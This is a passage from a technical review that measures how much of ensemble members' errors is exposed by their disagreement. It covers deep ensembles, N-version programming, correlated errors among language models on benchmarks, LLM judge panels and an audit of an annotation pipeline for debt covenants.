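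Those percentages exclude noise. If the test inputs follow the training distribution, the noise variance averages 0.44, and disagreement accounts for less than 2 per cent of a member's total squared error.

### What new random seeds leave constant

Jiménez and colleagues list five sources of error besides noise. The table shows which of them vary between networks under two ways of retraining, and so can produce disagreement.

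| Source | What causes it | Varies with new seeds | Varies with new seeds and fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | No model of the chosen type matches the truth | No | No |
| Estimation bias | Limited data and regularisation pull the typical trained model away from the best one of its type | No | No |
| Data uncertainty | Another training set of the same size would give a different model | No | Yes |
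| Procedural uncertainty | Starting weights and the order of the data differ between runs | Yes | Yes |
| Distributional uncertainty | The new inputs differ in kind from the training data | No | No |

Bias consists of approximation error and estimation bias, and variance consists of data and procedural uncertainty. When the members share a training set, data uncertainty becomes the covariance term c. Jiménez and colleagues expect approximation error to vanish for flexible neural networks, which can approximate almost any function, leaving estimation bias as the main concern. Regularisation typically lowers variance and raises bias, so it can reduce disagreement while increasing the error that disagreement cannot detect.

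Networks in an ensemble often disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) examined this with ensembles of five networks that classify photographs. The networks disagreed more on photographs from a different collection, but each network's own forecasts were also less certain there. When the individual networks were equally uncertain about familiar and unfamiliar photographs, they disagreed nearly as much on one as on the other. Most of the warning that an input was unfamiliar was therefore already present in each network's own probabilities, and a user could have had it without comparing networks.

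### How much of the variance comes from seeds

To measure the variance that a deep ensemble misses, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 fresh training sets from the synthetic function and trained ten networks on each. The ensemble's disagreement was systematically smaller than the variance across these 200 networks, and much closer to the part of that variance due to random seeds.

They repeated the exercise on records of New York taxi trips, predicting the logarithm of each trip's duration. They could not draw new trips from the true process, so they divided 1.2 million records into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. Their results imply a total variance of about 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from seeds and 0.0033 from data. An ordinary deep ensemble estimated 0.0083, so it captured most of the seed variance but only 64 per cent of the total.

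Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, judged deep ensembles more favourably. They used mutual information to measure how much the classifiers' forecasts differed. Mutual information is the entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the individual forecasts. Entropy measures how evenly a forecast spreads its probability over the classes. When all members give the same forecast, mutual information is zero.

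For each task, they made many versions of one training set by randomly reweighting its examples, then trained an ensemble on each version. The CIFAR-10 photographs alone required 650 networks. Networks within an ensemble differ because of their seeds, while the ensembles' average forecasts differ because of the data. The table gives the ratio of data variation to seed variation, measured as the slope of a line fitted across test inputs. It also gives the seeds' share of the total variation implied by that ratio.

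| Task | Data part ÷ seed part | Implied share from seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.11 | 90% |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.30 | 77% |
| Topics of news articles | 0.37 | 73% |
| Skin lesions | 0.66 | 60% |

An ordinary deep ensemble's uncertainty estimates were 84 to 98 per cent as large as the part due to the random seed, and ranked inputs in nearly the same order. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work well because they capture the larger component of this kind of uncertainty.

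The taxi results agree with that, since seeds supplied about 74 per cent of the variance, well within Jain and Bates's range. Jiménez and colleagues also found the seed part larger at almost every point of their synthetic task. But the two papers differ in what they count. The percentages in the table are shares of variance and exclude bias. Jain and Bates's theory assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true probabilities exactly, which they acknowledge can be unrealistic for deep networks. A deep ensemble could therefore capture 90 per cent of the variance and still reveal very little of the error.

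Other design choices also kept some error out of the measured variance. The skin-lesion networks all used features from a single pretrained network, and the news classifiers all started from one pretrained language model. A fault in either pretrained model would recur in every ensemble member, so neither part of the variance would include it. The resampling method also affected the results. When Jain and Bates drew examples at random with replacement, which omits some of them, the ratio rose from 0.11 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and fell slightly, from 0.66 to 0.61, on skin lesions. The seed part remained larger in all these tests, and also when they cut the CIFAR-10 training set to a twentieth of its size.

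Jain and Bates suggest that enlarging an ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would. That can be good advice for reducing variance, but a larger ensemble does not reduce bias, and more data might.

### Models that fit their training data perfectly

For right-or-wrong answers, Theisen and colleagues related disagreement to what a majority vote gains. They define the improvement rate as the fraction of the members' average error rate that voting removes. If there are K possible answers and r is the disagreement–error ratio, their theorem states

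r ≥ improvement rate ≥ (2(K − 1)r − (3K − 4)) ÷ K

The upper bound follows from two facts. First, voting can correct a member's error only where the member disagrees with the vote, so the gain is at most the rate of that disagreement. Second, a random member matches the most popular answer at least as often as it matches another random member's answer, so members disagree with the vote no more often than they disagree with each other. The gain is therefore at most the rate at which members disagree with each other, and dividing that rate by the average error rate gives r.

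The lower bound depends on the competence condition, which Theisen and colleagues found to hold on held-out data across their tasks. With two possible answers, the bound simplifies to r − 1. If r is 1.2, voting therefore removes at least 20 per cent of the average error. If r is 0.5, voting is not guaranteed to reduce the error and can remove at most 50 per cent of it. In the earlier example of a thousand questions, r is 0.78 and an unlimited ensemble's vote removes 51 per cent of the errors.

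Theisen and colleagues first measured the ratio in simple classifiers whose size they could adjust. The ratio rose with size until the models were just large enough to make no errors on their training data, then declined and eventually fell below 1. They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of network width and training settings. Every ensemble with a ratio below 1 consisted of networks that fitted their training data perfectly.

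They found the same with 25 versions of BERT, an early language model, each pretrained from a different random starting point. The ratio was below 1 after further training on each of seven language tasks. On a task with two possible answers, this means a second version disagreed with the first on fewer than half of the first version's errors.

Random forests were the exception. Their ratio also rose until the trees fitted the training data perfectly, but then stayed level. A tree stops growing once it has separated all its training examples, whereas a neural network can be made larger without limit. So fitting the training data perfectly doesn't by itself imply low disagreement.

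Jiang and colleagues' earlier averages for CIFAR-10 are consistent with the network results. The ratio was 0.91 for their networks that differed only in starting weights.

### Disagreement in larger networks

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST and varied the networks' width. Wider networks disagreed less, although their accuracy stayed about the same. They also disagreed less on pictures of clothing and house numbers, which they had not seen in training. The experiment reproduced a result that Fellaji and Pennerath reported in 2024.

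The smaller disagreement was still useful for ranking inputs, and it separated clothing from digits slightly better with wider networks. But a fixed threshold chosen for narrow networks would flag fewer inputs if applied to wide ones.

Kirsch's proposed explanation is that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble because it averages over many internal parts. To show the effect of such averaging, he divided 24 image classifiers into groups and compared the groups' average forecasts. The averages of larger groups disagreed less. The same happens in the formulas for squared loss. If each new member is the average of k networks, the spread between members falls from v − c to (v − c)/k, while noise, bias and the shared part of the variance stay the same. As k grows, disagreement therefore reveals a smaller share of the remaining error.

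It is less certain whether this happens inside wide networks. Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by training masks that switch off different parts of it. The extracted networks largely recovered the disagreement of a full ensemble. However, the training objective for the masks rewarded differences between them, so the extraction may have created some of that disagreement. Kirsch claims only that the result is consistent with his explanation.

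### Disagreement produced by the training objective

An objective that rewards disagreement can also produce it without improving the combined answer. Most deep ensembles avoid this because each network minimises its own loss. Joint training instead minimises the loss of the combined answer directly, which under squared loss rewards ambiguity as well as accurate members.

In the earlier example with four predictions, lowering one by 8 and raising another by 8 increased the exposed share from 28 to 86 per cent without changing the combined answer. Joint training would not penalise this change. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, call such offsetting shifts learner collusion.

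To find out whether it happens in practice, they trained networks on four regression data sets with the objective

(1 − β) × average member error + β × combined error

Setting β to 0 trains the networks independently, and setting it to 1 trains them jointly. Ambiguity on test data stayed fairly low for most values of β but rose sharply as β approached 1, often to well above the combined answer's squared error. Wherever ambiguity exceeded that error, the exposed share was above 50 per cent.

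Jeffares and colleagues then removed the simplest kind of offset, a constant one. They calculated how far each network's predictions lay above or below the ensemble's on average, and subtracted that amount. The combined predictions did not change, but at β = 1 about half of the ambiguity disappeared. They also dropped some of the networks at random. This raised the error much more after joint training, as one would expect if the dropped networks had been cancelling the offsets of those that remained.

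The jointly trained ensembles were also less accurate. On ImageNet, independent training gave higher accuracy for all eight architectures tested, by 4 to 14 percentage points. Jeffares and colleagues cite two other groups who found the same disadvantage at around the same time. On one of the four regression data sets, however, the extra ambiguity had little effect on the combined error. A high exposed share is therefore poor evidence of a good ensemble unless one knows how the members were trained.

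### Programs written by different people

In all these experiments, the members came from closely related training runs. In an older experiment, the members were programs written by different people. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption behind multi-version programming that separately written programs fail independently.

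Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version then went through a million automated tests, according to Jack Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*. Knight and Leveson concluded that the versions' errors were not independent for this particular problem. *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were individually extremely reliable, but that more than one of them failed on the same input substantially more often than expected.

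Brilliant and colleagues looked for the causes of the coincident failures in their 1990 paper. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a few categories of fault accounted for most of these failures. Brilliant and colleagues also concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent such faults. That fits the idea that some inputs are hard for nearly everyone, because changing a programmer's tools does not make those inputs easier.

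Some supporters of multi-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Hatton later partly replicated the work with a different problem, and again the failures were not independent. But he found that several versions could still be usefully more reliable than one.

Those two findings are compatible because, as in Eckhardt and Lee's example, failures can be far from independent and still seldom coincide. Very reliable programs fail so rarely that even a few joint failures are far more than we would expect if the programs failed independently.

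Language models make this kind of experiment much cheaper to run. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a design with twelve models, 224 programming problems, five programming languages and three ways of prompting. Researchers can change the model while keeping the language and prompt fixed, or keep the model and change the other two. They can also compare ensembles that mix models or languages with those that don't. Knight and Leveson's programmers would have remembered the problem if they had been asked to solve it again in another language.

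### Why the shares do not transfer

Controlled experiments are good at establishing causes. When Jeffares and colleagues change only β and ambiguity rises sharply, the change in the objective caused the rise. Such experiments can also refute a general claim with one clear case. The left side of the synthetic function shows that close agreement between ten networks does not guarantee a small error, even when the task has a single input and almost no noise.

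The percentages depend on the experimenter's choices, which affect every term in the formula for the exposed share. In the synthetic task, x⁴ sets the noise. Scoring the ten networks against the true curve instead of noisy labels raises the limit on the exposed share from 2 per cent to about a quarter, but neither number describes deep ensembles in general.

The share of error that disagreement can detect depends just as much on what varies between the members, as the comparison of new seeds with fresh data showed. Larger training sets, wider networks and stronger regularisation also change this share, though not always in the same direction.

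An ensemble of commercial language models differs from these experiments in nearly all of those respects. Its members come from a few companies whose training data partly overlaps, and no outsider can retrain them 200 times to estimate v and c. Nobody chose the distribution of questions that users ask. Measuring the exposed share of such an ensemble requires giving its members questions of the relevant kind with known answers and counting the errors on which they disagree.

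## Measurements on language models with known answers

When a typical language model gets a multiple-choice question wrong, a second model from another company gives a different answer about two thirds of the time. That estimate comes from two sets of leaderboard results collected for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). One set has 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and the other has 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The newest HELM models dated from October 2024, and the Hugging Face models were of the same generation, including Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5.

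### Pairs of models on multiple-choice questions

Kim and colleagues mainly report how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On HELM, where each question has four options, the models did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if each had picked a wrong option at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

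This rate leaves out the questions that only one of the two models gets wrong, so it is not an exposed share. According to the paper's regressions, two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 69 per cent of all questions and on 24 per cent of the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. They therefore disagree on 31 per cent of all questions. At least one model is wrong whenever they disagree, so these disagreements are the other 76 per cent of the questions that at least one gets wrong. At least one model therefore errs on 41 per cent of all questions, and both give the same wrong answer on 9.8 per cent.

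Matching answers make up 60 per cent of the joint errors, so both models err on 9.8 ÷ 0.6, or 16.3 per cent, of questions. The average error rate is half the sum of 41 and 16.3, or about 28.6 per cent. The exposed share is 1 − 9.8 ÷ 28.6, or 66 per cent. The same steps give 70 per cent on Hugging Face for models that also differ in architecture. Both results are approximate because they combine separate averages.

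Many of the exposed errors are on questions that both models answer wrongly but differently. If every joint error counted as hidden, the exposed share would fall to 43 per cent on HELM and 25 per cent on Hugging Face. The drop is larger on Hugging Face because its questions have ten options, which gives two wrong models more ways to differ.

More accurate models made more similar errors. By the same regressions, if both HELM models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the share of errors that disagreement exposes falls from 66 to about 55 per cent. But the models also share a wrong answer, which disagreement cannot detect, on fewer questions (6.5 per cent instead of 9.8).

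Hidden errors also distort evaluation when one model's answers serve as the answer key for another. The second model then gets credit for every wrong answer the two share and loses credit for every question that only it gets right. Kim and colleagues found on both leaderboards that this kind of scoring overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the one used as the key, especially those from the same company or model family as that model.

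They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10, and rated 450 of the pairs themselves. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65. If the two models' errors also have the same average and the same spread, then by the ambiguity formula their disagreement can reveal at most half of 1 − 0.65, or about 18 per cent, of their squared error. For an unlimited number of such models, the limit is 35 per cent. Some of the correlation comes from the human ratings, though. Each error is a model's rating minus the human one, so an unusually harsh human rating makes every model look too generous.

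### Pairs judging true and false claims

A second model exposed a smaller share of the errors on true-or-false claims. Gorbett and colleagues, who devised the consistency floor, also measured false agreement against known answers. They tested 15 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families. GPT-J dates from 2021. Six more recent models can reason before answering, but the researchers had them answer directly. For these measurements they added a fifth data set, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

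Coverage is the share of the more accurate probe's false acceptances in which the other probe rejects the claim. It averaged 39 per cent for logistic probes and 43 per cent for mass-mean probes, so the other probe would fail to reject about six in ten of the false claims that the more accurate one accepts.

The figures here should be lower than on the leaderboards for two reasons. A reader can be wrong about a false claim only by accepting it, so two readers that are both wrong always agree. Coverage also counts only the better reader's errors, and a weaker reader is likely to share many of them because it makes more errors. Among the three families with more than one model, logistic probes had an average error rate of about 17 per cent and a false agreement rate of 8.4 per cent. A second probe therefore exposed about half of an average probe's errors.

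Coverage also depended heavily on how the researchers read a model's verdict. The table gives the median coverage for pairs of models on three of the data sets.

| What judged the claims | Simple facts | Whether one text implies another | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text outputs | 3% | 16% | 1% |
| Mass-mean probes | 63% | 48% | 47% |
| Logistic probes | 88% | 51% | 54% |

The text outputs did badly because they were biased toward "yes". If a model accepts every claim, disagreement with it cannot reveal another model's false acceptances, however different the two models are.

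With the yes-bias removed, Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement on 13.3 per cent of false claims for text outputs and 9.1 per cent for mass-mean probes. Each figure is the product of the two readers' error rates (the rate expected if their errors were independent) plus the covariance between their errors. The product was 9.3 per cent for text outputs and 5.4 per cent for probes, while the covariance was similar, at 4.0 and 3.7 per cent. Probes therefore shared fewer errors because they made fewer errors overall, not because their errors were more independent.

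### Nine judges on one panel

With more members, the exposed share can be much higher. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven developers each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The label was the most common answer among 100 human annotators. The judges ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

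The judges made between 282 and 356 errors each, with an average of 325. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those. Those 29 make up about 9 per cent of an average judge's errors, so disagreement exposed the other 91 per cent.

The panel was less successful at producing right answers. Its majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. On three other sets of 1,000 items, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more correlated and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent.

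The two effective votes in the title come from a formula used in survey sampling. It gives the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's does. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391 between two judges' errors, the result is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1 ÷ 0.391).

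A panel of nine judges can be worth two votes and still expose 91 per cent of its members' errors. Effective votes measure how well errors cancel when the judges' verdicts are combined, and a majority vote is right only if enough judges are right. Exposing an error takes only one dissenter among the other eight judges. With a single other judge, the formula for pairs gives 41 per cent if there are only two possible answers, and the third answer available here would raise that somewhat.

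### How much dissent to act on

The judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, so exposing 91 per cent of an average judge's errors meant flagging 68 per cent of the items. For someone who uses the panel's majority vote, the vote's own errors matter more. The vote was wrong on 280 items, of which 251 were disputed and 29 were unanimous. Reviewing all the disputed items would find 90 per cent of these errors, compared with 68 per cent on average for reviewing 681 items chosen at random.

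The paper reports results for each vote split, so we can compare stricter rules. A dissenter here is a judge who did not give the most common answer.

| Flag an item if | Items flagged | Vote errors found | Share of all vote errors | Flagged items on which the vote was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any judge dissents | 681 | 251 | 90% | 37% |
| At least two judges dissent | 503 | 213 | 76% | 42% |
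| At least three judges dissent | 344 | 157 | 56% | 46% |

Requiring two dissenters instead of one avoids 178 reviews but misses 38 more errors. No rule in the table cleanly separates right votes from wrong ones. Even with three or more dissenters, the vote was right slightly more often than wrong.

Agreement was nevertheless informative, since the vote was right on 91 per cent of unanimous items and 63 per cent of disputed ones. Treating unanimity as near-certainty would be a mistake, because 9.1 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong, compared with the roughly 0.02 per cent expected if the judges had erred independently.

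### Mixing model families

Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors only slightly. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. A shared architecture added 8 points on Hugging Face. These differences are small compared with the average agreement rates of 42 and 60 per cent.

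Some models from different companies make almost the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22 per cent of HELM questions, and they gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of those. Palmyra's total error rate was also about 22 per cent, so comparing its answers with text-unicorn's would reveal almost none of Palmyra's errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

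The pattern was similar among the nine judges, whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 for the two pairs that shared a developer and 0.39 for the other pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

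Gorbett and colleagues show why a lower correlation may not help much. The table compares pairs from the same family with pairs from different families.

| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

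The comparison is somewhat unfair to mixed pairs because two of the five families had only one model each, and those models, which were less accurate than average, appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, false agreement between logistic probes was 8.4 per cent for both kinds of pair. For mass-mean probes it was still lower in mixed pairs, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8, but this difference disappeared among models of similar size.

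Reducing the correlation lowers only the covariance part of false agreement. For mass-mean probes in the families with several models, that part fell from 4.9 to 3.8 per cent of false claims, while the product of the error rates stayed at about 5 per cent. False agreement rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so measuring a pair is far more informative than knowing who built the models.

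### When every model is wrong

Chen measured the all-wrong rate β on pools of up to 67 models from 21 providers. The largest pool, a snapshot of the market in June 2026, ranged from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open models. The science questions came from the graduate-level GPQA-Diamond set.

| Task | Models | Questions | All models wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
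| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% | Up to 3% |
| Science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

On MATH-500, the best model was right 83.6 per cent of the time, so it made about 54 errors. At most 17 of them could be hidden, so disagreement with the other models exposed at least 69 per cent. On the programming problems, disagreement exposed at least 55 per cent of the best model's roughly 11 errors and at least 86 per cent of the average model's roughly 35. The best model's percentage is lower because every model got the same five problems wrong, and five is a larger share of 11 errors than of 35.

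These figures are minimums because β also counts questions on which the models gave different wrong answers. In the nine judges' data, all nine were wrong on 51 items but gave the same wrong answer on only 29. On the other 22 they split between the two wrong labels, so disagreement flagged those items. Treating all 51 as hidden would raise the hidden share from 9 to 16 per cent.

The overstatement is probably larger in mathematics, where the number of possible wrong answers is unlimited and an error is hidden only if all 67 models give the same one. Chen recorded whether each answer was right but not what the wrong answers were, so anywhere from 0 to 17 of the 17 failures on MATH-500 could be hidden errors.

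On the science questions, β depended strongly on the form of the task. Chen first gave models the questions with answer options, then asked for free responses without the options. The all-wrong rate on the same 79 questions rose from about zero to 12.7 per cent. For the 11 models that answered both versions, average accuracy fell from 66 to 51 per cent.

Lucky guesses partly explain why the all-wrong rate is low when questions come with answer options. If 18 models knew nothing and guessed independently among four options, they would all be wrong on only about 0.6 per cent of questions. With 52 models, the figure would be about three in ten million. A multiple-choice test can therefore have an all-wrong rate near zero even if no model knows the answer to some of its questions.

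Removing the answer options has two opposing effects on what disagreement can reveal. A model that doesn't know the answer can no longer pick it by luck and so contradict the wrong answers. But models that err can also err in more ways, so their wrong answers are less likely to match. β reflects only the first effect. On the free-response questions, the best of the 11 models made about 18 errors, and disagreement exposed at least 45 per cent of them.

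The measurements also support Chen's argument that data on pairs of models are not enough to infer how often a whole pool fails. A Gaussian copula fitted to the pairs on MATH-500 predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1 per cent, about two fifths of the actual rate. The prediction was accurate for pools of two models but fell further below the actual rate as the pool grew, as the common-shock model predicts. Because there were only 17 all-wrong questions, the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4 times the prediction.

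Detecting an error is also much easier than choosing the right answer. In a separate test of 15 models on a mix of benchmarks, a perfect selector would have been right on 96.7 per cent of questions, compared with 92.3 per cent for the best single model. The best of Chen's four routers achieved about 9 per cent of the possible gain, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and two did worse than always using the best model.

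### Repeated samples of one model

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, drew eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions (59 per cent), and the agreed answer was wrong on 100 of those (13.4 per cent). On a set of expert-level questions, 79 per cent of unanimous answers were wrong.

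These counts put the exposed share between 39 and 84 per cent. The eight samples disagreed on about 518 MedQA questions. At least one sample was wrong on each of these, so the average sample made between 65 and 518 errors on them, in addition to the 100 hidden errors.

Deliberation can remove disagreement without correcting the answer. The system in this study retrieves documents about any disputed point and samples again until all eight answers agree or eight rounds have passed. Every question that converges therefore ends in full agreement. Questions that took more rounds were wrong more often, so keeping only the final vote discards useful evidence. On MedQA, a score based on how the agreement formed separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.51 for the final vote.

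A wrong majority among repeated samples usually reflects a stable preference for a particular wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, using public data from an audit by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answered each question 50 times per run over several runs. They simulated samples with the same chance of being right on every question. On GPQA-Diamond, the simulated majority was wrong in at most 0.6 per cent of runs for three of the four sets of GPT-4.1 data, and in 8.8 per cent for the fourth. In the actual data, it was wrong in 42 to 60 per cent. The average accuracy of a sample therefore barely predicts how often the majority will be wrong.

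Zhang and colleagues then estimated each question's own distribution of answers from its other runs and drew 50 independent simulated samples from it. These samples reproduced 81 to 93 per cent of the agreement in wrong GPT-4.1 majorities on GPQA-Diamond, and 59 to 78 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition without answer options. For five newer open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, they reproduced nearly all the agreement on both benchmarks.

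When the simulation reproduces all the agreement, the samples behave like independent draws from fixed probabilities, as the formula with p(w) assumes. Drawing more samples can then expose more errors, but it will not correct the majority vote.

The unexplained agreement on AIME suggests that GPT-4.1's preferences varied from run to run, and allowing for such variation more than accounted for that agreement. If the preferences did vary, samples spread over several runs would expose more errors than the same number from one run. However, the GPT-4.1 and open-weight data were sampled using different procedures, which may explain the contrast between the models.

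Tan and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that errors repeated across samples were no less frequent in larger models. All four families of detection methods they tested performed poorly on these errors.

### Finding errors on which the members agree

Errors that disagreement cannot detect may still be detectable in other ways. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two probes both accepted by how close the less confident probe was to rejecting them. Of the 10 per cent of claims nearest to rejection, 23 per cent were false, compared with 10 per cent of all the claims both probes accepted. The ranking needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes, and it separated false from true claims with an AUC of 0.77 for logistic probes and 0.71 for mass-mean probes.

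Surprisingly, a detector trained on the activations of both models did no better than one trained on those of the better model alone. The detectors also transferred poorly. With mass-mean probes, the AUC fell from 0.82 on the kind of data used in training to about 0.65 on a new data set.

Wang and colleagues tested unanimous answers by having the model look for evidence against its own conclusion and then answer again. Wrong answers changed 14 to 27 per cent of the time, and correct ones 3 to 6 per cent. Most unanimous errors therefore remained, as one would expect if the model lacked the knowledge to recognise them. They also combined this test with a check on whether the eight written justifications supported one another. Answering only the 55 per cent of unanimous MedQA questions that scored best on the combined measure reduced the error rate from 13.4 to 9.0 per cent.

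Gorbett and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Gorbett and Jana (2026), which used how improbable one model rates another's answer to detect confident errors that a single model's own uncertainty misses. A second model can assign a low probability to an answer even when that answer is its own top choice, so this signal carries information that a vote discards.

### Wrong and contested labels

Mistakes in the answer key can inflate the hidden share. If a label is wrong and every model gives the right answer, the result looks like a unanimous error. Suppose this explained 10 of the nine judges' 29 unanimous errors. Correcting the labels would also remove 10 errors from each judge's total, and the hidden share would fall from 9 per cent (29 ÷ 325) to 6 per cent (19 ÷ 315). The effect grows as models improve, because accurate models make few real errors but are still marked wrong when they answer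 correctly and the label is wrong. A wrong label can also conceal a real unanimous error, if all the models give the same wrong answer as the key.

When human annotators disagree about an item, it may be unclear whether the models made a mistake. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the sample on which the annotators disagreed most, and only 5 were in the third on which they disagreed least. On average, 35 per cent of the annotators chose the panel's wrong answer. Part of what looks like shared bias on these items is noise in the labels. But contested items do not account for all the shared error, because on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

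Label mistakes can make two accurate models look more alike than they are, because both will seem to err on the same mislabelled items. Gorbett and colleagues considered whether this explained why their probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text outputs. Bad labels are unlikely to be the cause, because the difference in correlation was largest on the simple facts, which have almost no label mistakes, and reversed on TruthfulQA, their noisiest data set.

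Free responses also require deciding which answers count as right. Chen had five language models grade the science answers, and the 12.7 per cent all-wrong rate is based on their majority verdict. The rate rises to 24.1 per cent if all five graders must accept an answer for it to count as right, and falls to 3.8 per cent if one grader's approval is enough. Even automatic grading can go wrong. An early version of Chen's software, which looked for the first letter that could be an answer, misjudged one wordy model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

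For the programming task, Chen guarded against such faults by keeping only problems on which the grader accepted a solution known to be correct. This left a small sample, 63 of 140 problems, but makes it unlikely that a broken test caused all 18 models to fail.

### Exposed and flagged shares compared

The table lists the exposed shares and, where the data allow, the flagged share (the fraction of all items on which any two members disagreed). The number of members only partly explains the differences between rows. The other members are likely to share more of a better member's errors, so the figures for the best member are lower than they would be for an average one. The minimums also count every question that all members got wrong as hidden.

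| Task | Members | Whose errors | Exposed share | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM questions | 2 models | Average member | 66% | 31% |
| Hugging Face questions | 2 models | Average member | 70% | 52% |
| False claims | 2 logistic probes | Better member | 39% | – |
| False claims | 2 mass-mean probes | Better member | 43% | – |
| Medical exam questions | 8 samples of one model | Average member | 39–84% | 41% |
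| Relations between sentences | 9 models | Average member | 91% | 68% |
| Science, free response | 18 models | Best member | At least 45% | – |
| Competitive programming | 18 models | Best member | At least 55% | – |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 models | Best member | 100% | – |
| Mathematics | 67 models | Best member | At least 69% | – |

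## Audits of working annotation pipelines

On a benchmark, each model usually gets the complete question. In a working pipeline, software often selects the text the models read, one prompt defines what they should look for, and fixed checks discard some of their answers. Each step can add the same error to every model's output, on top of the errors models already share on benchmarks.

### One changed rule in a covenant pipeline

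Gun audited a pipeline, built for accounting research, that finds debt covenants in American companies' annual reports. A covenant is a condition in a loan agreement. Many set a numerical limit, such as a cap on the company's debt relative to its earnings, and lenders gain new rights if the company breaks it. The pipeline labels each filing yes or no according to whether the filing states such a limit.

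The audit covered 15,600 filings from 2000 to 2025, which Gun weighted to represent about 166,000. Four open-weight models (two versions of Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Nemotron 3 Super) read the same passages with the same prompt. Keyword rules had selected the passages, which typically made up about 12 per cent of a document. The same three checks determined which of the models' findings counted.

Some companies attach their loan agreements to the report as exhibits. The models had already extracted covenants from both the main body and the exhibits, so Gun could include or exclude the exhibits without rerunning any model.

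| Measure | Main body only | Body and exhibits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings that each model flags | 20.0–22.2% | 22.8–24.8% | +2.6 to +3.0 |
| Disagreement between two models | 5.3–6.2% | 5.4–6.2% | −0.04 to +0.30 |
| Filings on which all four models agree | 89.2% | 88.9% | −0.2 |
| Rise in flagged filings from 2000–2006 to 2020–2025 | 12.8–13.6 points | 7.4–7.8 points | −5.4 to −6.0 |

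Disagreement hardly changed because the models mostly switched answers together, and by Gun's lemma such switches cancel. The smaller Gemma model and Nemotron, the pair whose disagreement increased most, both switched from no to yes on 384 filings. They began to disagree on another 102 and stopped disagreeing on 54, a net increase of 48 disagreements, while each model gained more than 440 positive filings.

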